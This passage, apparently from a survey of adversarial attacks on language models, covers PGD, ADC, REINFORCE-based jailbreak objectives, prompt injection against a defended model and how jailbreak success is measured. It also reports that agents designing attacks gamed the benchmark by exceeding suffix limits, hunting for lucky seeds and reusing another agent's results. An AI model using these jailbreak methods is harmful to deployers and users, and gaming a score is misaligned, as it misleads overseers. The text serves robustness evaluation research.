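A continuous relaxation adapts PGD to text by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search, which makes small steps possible. Early attacks of this kind, including the GBDA attack that Zou and colleagues used for comparison, almost never succeeded against chatbots. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that worked.

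Their attack gives every token $w$ at every suffix position $i$ a weight $X_{i,w}$. The weights at a position are never negative and add up to 1, which makes them a point on what mathematicians call the probability simplex. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$v_i = \sum_{w} X_{i,w} \, E_w \qquad \text{with } X_{i,w} \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_w X_{i,w} = 1$$

A real token is the special case of a one-hot vector. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, the attack adjusts 640,000 weights at once. Each step has four parts, shown here for one position and a vocabulary of three tokens with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

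1. **Gradient step.** The attack moves all weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose this gives (0.9, 0.3, −0.1), which is no longer a valid mixture.
2. **Projection onto the simplex.** It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1 again. Subtracting 0.1 gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). This is the nearest valid mixture, and the third token has dropped out.
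3. **Entropy control.** The attack measures how mixed the position is by the Gini index, 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 0.32, and for a single token it would be 0. If the current limit is 0.18, the attack pushes the weights apart to (0.9, 0.1, 0).
4. **Conversion to tokens.** It takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting suffix and saves that suffix if its loss is the lowest so far. The search then continues from the mixture.

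The first two parts correspond to PGD on images, with the simplex in place of the perturbation limit ε. The entropy limit follows a preset schedule during the run. Geisler and colleagues also let the suffix change length by giving each position a weight that fades it in or out of the model's attention. Conversion includes turning the tokens into text and back, according to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which adopts the same implementation. This check is needed because the model's tokeniser may split the text differently from how the attack assembled it.

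The weak point is the conversion from a mixture to a single token. In the toy example used earlier for GCG, the loss was 1 + (v − 1)², with the current token at v = 0 and Token B at v = 3. If these are the only two tokens, a mixture with weights 2/3 and 1/3 puts the model's input at v = 1, where the loss has its minimum of 1. Taking the token with the larger weight moves the input back to v = 0 and the loss back to 2, where the search began. Taking Token B would raise the loss to 5, so neither token keeps the improvement that gradient descent found.

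Entropy control is meant to limit this loss by keeping mixtures close to single tokens. In one example, the attack narrowed each position from about 65,000 possible tokens to about ten. Even so, it sometimes needed many steps before a conversion improved on the best suffix so far. Adding entropy control lowered the final loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin of error, and Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their attack's advantage over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

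On Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD made 28.2 steps per second and GCG made 0.3. The comparison somewhat favours PGD because Geisler and colleagues attacked 25 requests in parallel, divided the time among them, and tried 128 combinations of settings for PGD on 50 of the requests. They also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

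### From dense mixtures to single tokens

The attack by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, also optimises mixtures, but ties the restriction on them to the progress of the search. The attack, ADC, counts how many tokens of the target string the model still predicts wrongly and limits each position to

$$S = e^{\text{number of wrong target tokens}}$$

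tokens. With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With three it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single token and conversion changes nothing. For values in between, such as S = 1.2, four of the 20 positions keep two tokens and the other 16 keep one. After each gradient step, ADC sets all but the S largest weights to zero and rescales the rest.

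On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 96.2% with the adaptive limit. With fixed limits, it was 29.0% for one token per position, 62.3% for two and 0% for three. Without heavy momentum, the rate fell to 4.0%.

Hu and colleagues also offer a reason why relaxations like GBDA get stuck. These methods compute the token weights with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1. The gradient for a token is then proportional to its current weight, so a token whose weight has fallen close to zero can hardly recover. With projection, a token's weight can return from zero in a single step.

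Whether ADC beats GCG depends on the test. ADC succeeded on 96.2% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2 with 93% of GCG's computation, while GCG succeeded on 53.8%. But when the model had to reproduce an exact string, ADC succeeded 32.6% of the time and GCG 41.3%. A combined attack, which runs ADC with half as many starting points and then GCG for 100 steps, reached 75.4% on the exact strings with two thirds of GCG's computation.

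### One task for 33 methods

*Claudini* tests how well attacks can make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The task involves no judge, requests or refusals. The attacker controls the model's entire input of 15 tokens and tries to minimise the token-forcing loss. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the result reflects only the search. A good suffix should exist for every target, because the input has room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. A high loss therefore points to a fault in the attack, just as it does when an image attack fails with no limit on the perturbation.

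Each run is limited to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes twice as many. For a model with seven billion parameters and 25 tokens, the limit allows about 286,000 forward passes, slightly more than a complete GCG run uses with the original settings.

The benchmark covers five models with two to eight billion parameters. Each method got 100 tuning trials on Qwen2.5-7B with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. The table gives mean losses on targets not used for tuning.

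| Method | What it changes in GCG | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | Gradient | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO | Ranking of tokens | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| LSGM and middle-layer guidance | Gradient | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over steps | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | Swaps per step | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe Sampling | Cost of testing candidates | 4.10 | not tuned |
| GCG | – | 4.43 | 3.26 |
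| PGD | Replaced by mixtures | 4.44 | not reported |
| ADC | Replaced by mixtures | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | Swaps per step | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| ACG | Speed | 6.43 | not reported |
| GCG++ | Loss | 6.83 | not reported |

The values appear to be averages per target token, since a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 32,000 would score 10.4. If so, the correct token's typical probability was about 1% with GCG and about 4% with the best published method.

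The attacks that improve the gradient or the ranking did best, which fits the evidence that GCG's estimate is its main weakness. Reducing the computation per step helped less. Probe Sampling's loss was only 0.33 lower than GCG's, even though it would have run several times as many steps within the budget if it saved as much computation here as in its own tests. PGD and ADC only matched GCG, although their developers had reported large savings over it.

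One attempt to repair the estimate, Faster-GCG, did worse than GCG at equal compute. Its mean loss was about 10.8, more than twice GCG's, even though its penalty for distant tokens had improved the ranking in its developers' own measurements.

An attack that ranks low in the table may still work well against chatbots, because *Claudini* removes all parts that serve only jailbreaking, such as judges, penalties for refusals and rules that keep the text fluent. PGD normally gives the first target token five times the weight of the others, because the first word often decides whether a chatbot complies, but the benchmark weights all tokens equally. The benchmark also removes TAO's two-stage loss. SlotGCG is designed to choose where in a request to insert tokens, but the benchmark gives it no request, and half its suffix has to be fixed random tokens.

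The benchmark results match earlier evidence for at least one attack, though. ADC did worse than GCG on random strings for Llama-2, as it had on exact strings in tests by Hu and colleagues. Its large lead on jailbreaks of the same model evidently didn't come from reaching a lower loss on any given string.

### Tuning and attacks written by AI agents

Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about the level of the best published method with default settings. A new attack that beats untuned GCG may therefore be no better than tuned GCG. *Claudini* recommends that developers of new attacks tune the baselines as much as their own method.

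Settings tuned on one model can also be bad for another. Tuning improved ADC on Qwen but made it much worse on Llama-2:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC, default | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
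| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| LSGM and middle-layer guidance, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent-written method (version 82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The last row comes from the paper's main experiment, in which AI agents designed the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the code and results of the earlier methods, a script for measuring the loss, and access to GPUs. It repeatedly wrote a new search algorithm, ran it on five random targets, and used the result to plan the next one. After 100 such experiments on three of the models, two of its methods tied for the lowest mean loss, 1.85. Both also beat tuned GCG on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which the agent had not worked with.

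The agent reached this result mostly by recombining published ideas. Version 82 is ADC with a mild form of LSGM and retuned settings, and a second agent, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. When Opus 4.6 started with GCG alone instead of the full collection, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12 rather than 0.12. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm and describes the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

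The mean also obscures version 82's failure on Llama-2, where it did worse than GCG with default settings even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. No method in the benchmark is the strongest on every model. Tuned GCG reached the lowest loss on Llama-2, and ADC with default settings reached the lowest on Gemma-2-2B.

GPT-5.5, another of the agents, put the target itself into the starting suffix, which was possible because the suffix is longer than the target. Its loss on new targets for Qwen was 0.04, which means a typical probability of 96% per token. The researchers excluded the method because it improves the starting point rather than the search. But the result shows that nearly perfect suffixes exist for the task, while GCG with default settings ended its search on the same model at a loss of 7.62.

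When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD on images, the runs all ended at similar losses, but token attacks given equal compute on the same model stop at very different losses, and later methods keep finding lower ones. An evaluator who runs GCG once with its published settings will therefore understate how vulnerable a model is. The size of the error is unknown because, outside artificial tasks like this one, nobody knows the lowest loss that tokens can reach.

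### A test on a defended model

*Claudini* also tests whether better optimisation of random strings carries over to a realistic attack. The target is Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models trained to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in untrusted text. The test uses 50 harmless tasks, such as rewriting an email. The untrusted text contains an instruction to print one fixed, harmless word, followed by a 20-token suffix that the attack optimises. The attack succeeds if the model prints the word, so no judge is needed.

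On the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best methods from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best tuned baseline succeeded in 82%. On the eight-billion-parameter version, the two agents' methods succeeded in 84% and 92% of cases. The attacks had ten times the compute budget on the larger model, but each pass through it takes about nine times as much compute, so the number of passes was similar on both. The agents had developed these methods on other models and random strings, with no access to Meta-SecAlign. Testing the 70-billion-parameter model with only the strongest published attack, even carefully tuned, would have suggested that it resists about one injection in five.

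The 100% success rate applies to an attacker who can feed token IDs directly to the model. The experiment did not require suffixes to stay the same when converted to text and back, and *Claudini* notes that some may change. An attacker who has to plant ordinary text in an email or on a web page might succeed less often.

*Claudini* recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. However, agents that optimise a score will also exploit flaws in how it is measured. In another experiment, on an open-weight safety classifier, the agent's methods again beat the published ones. Late in one run, though, it began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting from suffixes left over from earlier runs. These tricks lowered the loss on the training example but failed on new ones. In another run, an agent found a second agent's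 solutions on the same machines and tried to build on them.

*Heads of Security* (2026) describes how developers of a prompt-injection defence used the method on their own system with stricter rules. The agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, could read the model's weights, gradients and all previous results, and could rewrite the search algorithm freely. The developers fixed the test cases, random seed, suffix length, target, budget and success criterion. They kept 100 evaluation cases hidden from the agent and used them only once, after choosing the final attack. The successful attacks were developed from Kimi K2.6's combination of ADC and LSGM.

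This is an automated form of adaptive attack, and like the manual form, it makes defences hard to compare. The agent attacks each defence with a different algorithm, so a lower success rate may only mean that the agent had a less productive run. It also takes a lot of compute. Each of *Claudini*'s agent runs occupied five data-centre graphics processors, whereas PGD on an image takes a few dozen passes through a small network.

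## What the attack optimises and how success is judged

GCG and its successors lower a loss, but an evaluator wants to know how often the model misbehaves. For image classifiers, the loss measures errors almost directly. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means the correct label has less than 10% of the probability, so another class has more and the classifier is wrong. A loss below 0.69 means the correct label has more than half, so the classifier is right. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the other nine classes share the rest, but an attack that keeps raising the loss will eventually cause an error.

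Exact-string tests on language models work in much the same way. If the token-forcing loss for a whole string is below 0.69, the string has a probability above one half, and so does each token given the ones before it. The model will then produce the string under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This is partly why random target strings are useful for comparing search algorithms.

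Producing the target text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak to succeed, because the target is only the opening of an answer. The model may produce that opening and then refuse, or do what the attacker wants without producing it.

### How a lower loss can mean less success

Let $L$ be the token-forcing loss on the opening, so that the model produces the opening with probability $p = e^{-L}$. Let $a$ be the chance of success after this opening, and $b$ the chance after any other beginning. Then

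$$P(\text{success}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The attack raises $p$. It gets no signal about $a$ or $b$, although both can change with every token it swaps.

Suppose a developer has instructed a model to discuss only cooking, and an evaluator tests whether a suffix can make it write a poem about a kettle. The target opening is "Here is a poem". The numbers below are invented.

| | Loss | Opening appears ($p$) | Success after the opening ($a$) | Success after another beginning ($b$) | Overall success |
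|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.11 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Suffix B | 1.61 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |

With suffix A, the model nearly always starts with the announcement the attacker wants, but then usually changes the subject back to cooking. With suffix B, it often skips the announcement and begins with the first line of the poem. GCG would keep suffix A and discard suffix B, even though suffix B works almost five times as often.

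In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG 800 times on four models and labelled the answers by hand, counting an answer as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90% of the attacks failed. At lower losses the models refused less often but gave more answers that were incomplete or off topic, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then started the model's answer with the opening that GCG optimises for, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The models stopped refusing outright, but the success rate did not rise significantly.

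More optimisation doesn't fix this. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens generally lowered the loss, but GCG's success rate rose only from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama-3-8B and fell from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2-9B. The attack was getting better at the wrong objective, so an evaluator who saw the success rates level off might wrongly conclude that the search had converged and the models were fairly robust.

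The standard opening can also be needlessly hard to produce. Llama-3 usually begins a helpful answer with "Here", but the standard target begins with "Sure". Shortening the target to begin with "Here" lowered the loss and raised the success rate. Zhu and colleagues then chose openings separately for each model and request, preferring those that were already fairly probable and that the model tended to continue as the attacker wanted. With a 20-token suffix, this raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 12.8% to 54.6%. With these openings, longer suffixes also helped, and 40 tokens raised the rate to 69.7%.

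### Rewarding whole answers

A more thorough repair drops the fixed opening as the goal and scores the answers that the model actually gives. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* defines the attack as a search for the suffix with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer and $R(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this expectation is the chance that the attack succeeds.

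Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the attack estimates the gradient from a few of them. REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning, makes this possible without differentiating through the judge. For $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\right] \nabla_e \log f_\theta(y_i \mid x, s)$$

where $e$ stands for the one-hot vectors of the suffix. Each answer's weight is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. The attack then looks for tokens that make the first answer more likely and the rest less likely. If all four scored the same, every weight would be zero, so the attack also includes a constant reward of 0.1 in the comparison. When every answer is useless, this pushes the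 search away from all of them.

Early in an attack, random sampling would rarely produce a successful answer, so the method uses up to four selected answers: one built on the usual target opening, one random sample, the greedy answer, and the most probable successful answer found so far. When only the random sample was added to ordinary GCG, the success rate on Llama-3-8B stayed near 35%. Including the successful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

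The new objective helped both GCG and the version of PGD that works on token mixtures. On 200 HarmBench requests, the success rates were:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

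The relative gain was largest on a version of Llama-3 defended with circuit breakers, a training method that makes a model's output turn into nonsense when it starts to answer a harmful request. Standard GCG succeeded against this model 2% of the time, which would have led an evaluator to judge the defence nearly perfect. GCG with REINFORCE succeeded 23% of the time.

Another experiment tested the REINFORCE objective without the gradient. An attack that swapped tokens at random and used this objective to choose among the results beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin on Llama-3. Poor attack results on jailbreak benchmarks may therefore often be due to a badly chosen objective rather than a weak search.

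The main reservation is that the GCG experiments used the same HarmBench judge for the reward and the final score, so the search could exploit the judge's mistakes. The PGD experiments used a smaller HarmBench judge for the reward and kept most of the gains, so the gains are unlikely to come entirely from such mistakes. But the two judges may share errors because both were made for the same benchmark.

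### Targets that follow the model

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the token-forcing loss but changes the target as the attack proceeds. In each round, the attack samples several answers from the model with the current suffix. It discards broken text and answers below a harmfulness threshold, then scores the rest on five criteria, including relevance and the absence of a refusal. The best answer becomes the target for about ten optimisation steps, and then the attack samples again. Because the target comes from the model's own output, it is already fairly probable, and it contains an actual answer rather than just an agreement to give one. If no sample qualifies, the attack draws more, and if progress stalls, it lengthens the suffix.

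The attack succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests for each of the 40 open models tested, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. It needed an average of 13.7 rounds and 7.3 suffix tokens. On four of the models, the strongest earlier attacks had an average success rate of 53.2%. The criteria for judging success were much the same as those for selecting the targets, which gave the attack an advantage over the earlier ones under this scoring.

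If the 100% success rate is even roughly right, this attack comes closer than GCG to what PGD offered on images, where it broke undefended models almost every time. Evaluators could then no longer rank these models by success rate, and would have to compare the effort needed to break each one, such as the number of rounds.

### One answer or many

GCG in its original form ends with one suffix and one greedy answer. Chatbots normally sample their answers at random, and a user can ask again. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

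$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If a suffix works 1% of the time, retrying it without changing it gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 50 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

A published comparison on Llama-2-13B reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. The paper also reports that, on another set of requests, sampling Llama-2-7B 50 times at a high temperature (a setting that makes the model's choices more random) gave a success rate of 83% with no attack. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on those requests, with a different judge. Some of the requests were mild enough that a model could reasonably answer them, which inflates both figures but doesn't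 explain why the best jailbreak gained so little over repeated sampling.

The effect of sampling more answers also depends on how success is spread across requests. Suppose one suffix always works on 20 requests in 100 and never on the others, while a second works 20% of the time on every request. With one answer per request, both average 20%. With 50 answers per request, if one success is enough, the first suffix still scores 20% and the second scores practically 100%.

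Differences like this can reverse a ranking of models. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG for 250 steps with the usual opening as the target, and also with an untargeted objective that only makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible.

| Model | Usual opening, 1 answer | Usual opening, 50 answers | Unpredictable first token, 1 answer | Unpredictable first token, 50 answers |
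|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | 6% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | 29% | 84% |
| Llama-2 7B, trained to recover | 4% | 52% | 1% | 55% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 1% | 7% |

Gemma is the more robust of the two undefended models when judged by one answer per request, but the less robust when judged by 50. The third model is a Llama-2 trained to return to a refusal even after an affirmative opening. This defence targets the weakness of the token-forcing loss, and it appears almost unbreakable when judged by one answer per request.

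Sampling also takes little compute. One GCG step takes as much as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, and one step of the REINFORCE version takes as much as sampling 392. When Beyer and colleagues moved part of the budget from optimisation to sampling, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute. Drawing all the samples from the final suffix worked about as well as spreading them over the intermediate ones. Testing every intermediate suffix therefore raises GCG's success rate partly because some of the discarded suffixes were good, and partly because 500 tests give the attack more chances to succeed than one.

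Optimisation still helps. On Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 samples without a suffix reached 65%, less than GCG reached with 50 samples. But optimisation helped mostly by preventing refusals. Among the answers that weren't refusals, the share that was seriously harmful hardly changed during the attack.

### What judges get wrong

Each additional answer is also another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39% of requests after 50 answers and on 99% after 500. In practice, the inflation may be smaller because errors are correlated: similar answers tend to mislead a judge in similar ways.

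For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, an attack succeeds on exactly half of the requests to each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. For model A, $t$ is 0.76 and $u$ is 0.16, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For model B, $t$ is 0.90 and $u$ is 0.30, which gives 60%. The same attack looks weak on one model and strong on the other, and the judge's overall accuracy gives no warning.

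An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - u}{t - u}$$

The correction works only if the error rates come from the same model and attack. When the judge is close to guessing, $t$ and $u$ are nearly equal, so the denominator approaches zero and no correction can recover the answer.

Judges did well in early validations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88% of 100 labelled examples, about half of them jailbreaks. Judges did worse on newer models that go off topic instead of refusing. In Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled data, about 10% of attacks on Gemma-2 succeeded, but existing judges put the rate as high as nearly 40%. The errors were all on incomplete or unfaithful answers, never on plain refusals.

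The largest audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, with 6,642 human labels. It measured how well one judge, JailJudge, separated successful from failed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. JailJudge scored 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the REINFORCE version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lower score is what one would expect if optimising against a judge produces answers that are hard for judges to classify.

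The audit's title slightly overstates the problem. To save labour, the researchers labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the near-chance accuracy applies to the doubtful answers that remained. Those answers still determine the measured success rate. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that submits up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

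Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The audit counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even with instructions that would not work, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted unrealistic answers as failures. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore depend on which definition is used.

Combining several judges helps only partly, because they share weaknesses. In the audit, judges were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges of which of two sources was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Panels of judges were less affected, but the wording still swayed them. Rando and colleagues also note that a defence can benefit from the judge's errors, since an output filter that resembles the judge may earn a near-perfect score while missing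 the same harmful answers the judge misses.

### What to fix before the attack runs

A default attack has to specify its objective, but a single fixed opening is a poor target because developers can train against it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes R2D2, a model trained against GCG. R2D2 resists other attacks that use the benchmark's target strings fairly well, but remains vulnerable to one in which another language model rewrites the prompt. It is safer to fix the rule that generates targets or rewards and let the targets vary with the model. The rule also has to cover invisible details such as whitespace, because in one test on Llama-2, mishandling a whitespace token at the start of the target reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

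The number of answers per request, the sampling settings and the choice of suffixes to test also need to be the same for every defence. A success rate over one answer describes a different risk from a success rate over, say, 50, because someone using a chatbot can try again, while an attacker who plants an instruction in an email may get only one attempt. Reporting the success rate for the same number of answers without a suffix would show how much the optimisation adds.

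The judge should be a fixed version of a public model, preferably not the model that supplied the attack's reward. Its error rates will still change with the attack and the defence. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. Narrower tests that check for a fixed target string need no judge.

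Finally, the budget should cover sampling as well as optimisation, and the evaluator should report success at several points within it, because the final rate doesn't show how quickly the attack succeeded. The evaluator should also report the remaining settings. When Beyer and colleagues varied only the chat template, token filter and numerical precision of GCG runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Small differences are also hard to detect with few requests. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%, so a defence that lowers the true rate from 50% to 45% could easily appear to have no effect.

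## What the failure of a token attack shows

Suppose a developer runs GCG on a new defence, with a sensible target and a reliable judge, and the attack never succeeds. The defence may be robust, but GCG may also have missed a suffix that works, or success may require something outside GCG's search, such as a conversation over several messages. The measured success rate is zero in all three cases, so its value as evidence of robustness depends on how often token attacks fail against vulnerable defences.

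### The likelihood ratio of a failed attack

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same evidence is under two hypotheses. For a failed attack $F$, it is

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(F \mid \text{robust})}{P(F \mid \text{not robust})} = \frac{1}{m}$$

The numerator is 1 if the judge makes no mistakes, because no attack can succeed against a robust defence. The denominator $m$ is the attack's miss rate, the share of vulnerable defences on which it fails. Multiplying the earlier odds of robustness by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. If one defence in ten is robust, the odds start at 1 to 9. If an attack with a miss rate of 5% fails, $\Lambda$ is 20 and the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%.

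The table compares this attack with one that misses 60% of vulnerable defences. Both miss rates are invented.

| Miss rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of robustness, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 69% | 95% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 16% | 63% |

Many failures of a weak attack could make up for this if they were independent. Six independent failures at a miss rate of 60% have a combined ratio of about 21, slightly more than one failure at 5%. But the failures on a benchmark of 200 requests usually aren't independent, because they share a cause in the defence being tested. If a defence makes the gradient unreliable, or if its developer trained it against the opening words that GCG uses as a target, GCG can fail on all 200 requests whether or not the defence is robust. Repeating the run with new random seeds doesn't remove the shared cause.

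The miss rate also has to be measured on models with similar defences. GCG succeeded on 99% of individual requests to Vicuna, but that result is little help in estimating how often it misses on a model trained to resist it. Developers are more likely to publish a defence if standard attacks fail against it, so those attacks probably miss more often on published defences than on defences in general.

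### Cases with a known solution

To measure an attack's miss rate, an evaluator needs cases where a successful input is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built such cases for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They kept every layer of a defended classifier except the last and, for each test image, trained a new last layer to distinguish altered copies well inside the perturbation limit from copies exactly at the limit. The original image is in the same class as the inner copies, so every copy at the limit is a valid adversarial example.

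They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the modified classifier. To see how hard each case was, they also tried about as many random perturbations as the attack had made queries. The original attack failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two.

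Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, applied the idea to text. Their results are now dated because they tested the attacks available just before GCG. These were GBDA, the early attack on token mixtures, and ARCA, a token-swapping attack that generalises HotFlip. With 30 tokens to change, ARCA made Vicuna produce a short toxic phrase at most 8% of the time, and GBDA at most 1%. These low rates meant either that Vicuna's safety training worked well or that the attacks were weak.

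To find out which, they built test cases on GPT-2 in three steps:

1. They took fragments of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, it is nearly always "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it a closing bracket.
2. They kept fragments with a very rare continuation, which GPT-2 produced with a probability of about one in a million.
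3. They asked each attack to find any preceding sequence that produced the rare continuation. The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the case.

The outputs are harmless, a program can check them exactly, and brute force has already found a solution to every case. The attacks nevertheless solved few of them, even with more tokens than the known solution used:

| Tokens the attacker controls | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
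|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed 89% of the cases, so the likelihood ratio of a failure was only 1.1. By comparison, if one sequence in a million works, 256,000 random guesses, the number of candidates in a standard GCG run, would solve about 23% of the cases. A gradient attack with that budget should do considerably better.

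Carlini, Nasr and colleagues conjectured that a better attack would break aligned text models. GCG confirmed this a month later, and its results on Vicuna leave little doubt that the earlier attacks were weak. The test cases may still be harder than jailbreaks, because their solutions are rare by design, whereas many different suffixes seem to jailbreak a model.

The random-string task in *Claudini* is known to be solvable. At equal compute, ARCA reached a mean loss of 7.11 and GCG reached 4.43. Token attacks have improved, but a model will rarely produce the whole string at a loss of 4.43, so GCG with its default settings would still fail in most such cases.

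### Miss rates from stronger attacks

Whenever a strong attack succeeds, it also creates a case with a known solution for any weaker attack that searches the same kind of suffix. Suppose the weaker attack succeeds on a share $a$ of the requests and the stronger one on a larger share $b$. At least $b$ of the requests then have a solution, so the weaker attack's miss rate on solvable requests is

$$m \ge \frac{b-a}{b}$$

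Applied to results for GCG and its successors, this gives:

| Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Model | Success rates | Miss rate, at least | Likelihood ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with REINFORCE | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% and 23% | 91% | 1.1 |
| GCG | GCG with REINFORCE | Llama-3 8B | 35% and 73% | 52% | 1.9 |
| Best published attack | Agent-written attack | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a safety classifier | 47.5% and 80% | 41% | 2.5 |
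| Best published attack, tuned | Agent-written attacks | Meta-SecAlign 70B | 82% and 100% | 18% | 5.6 |

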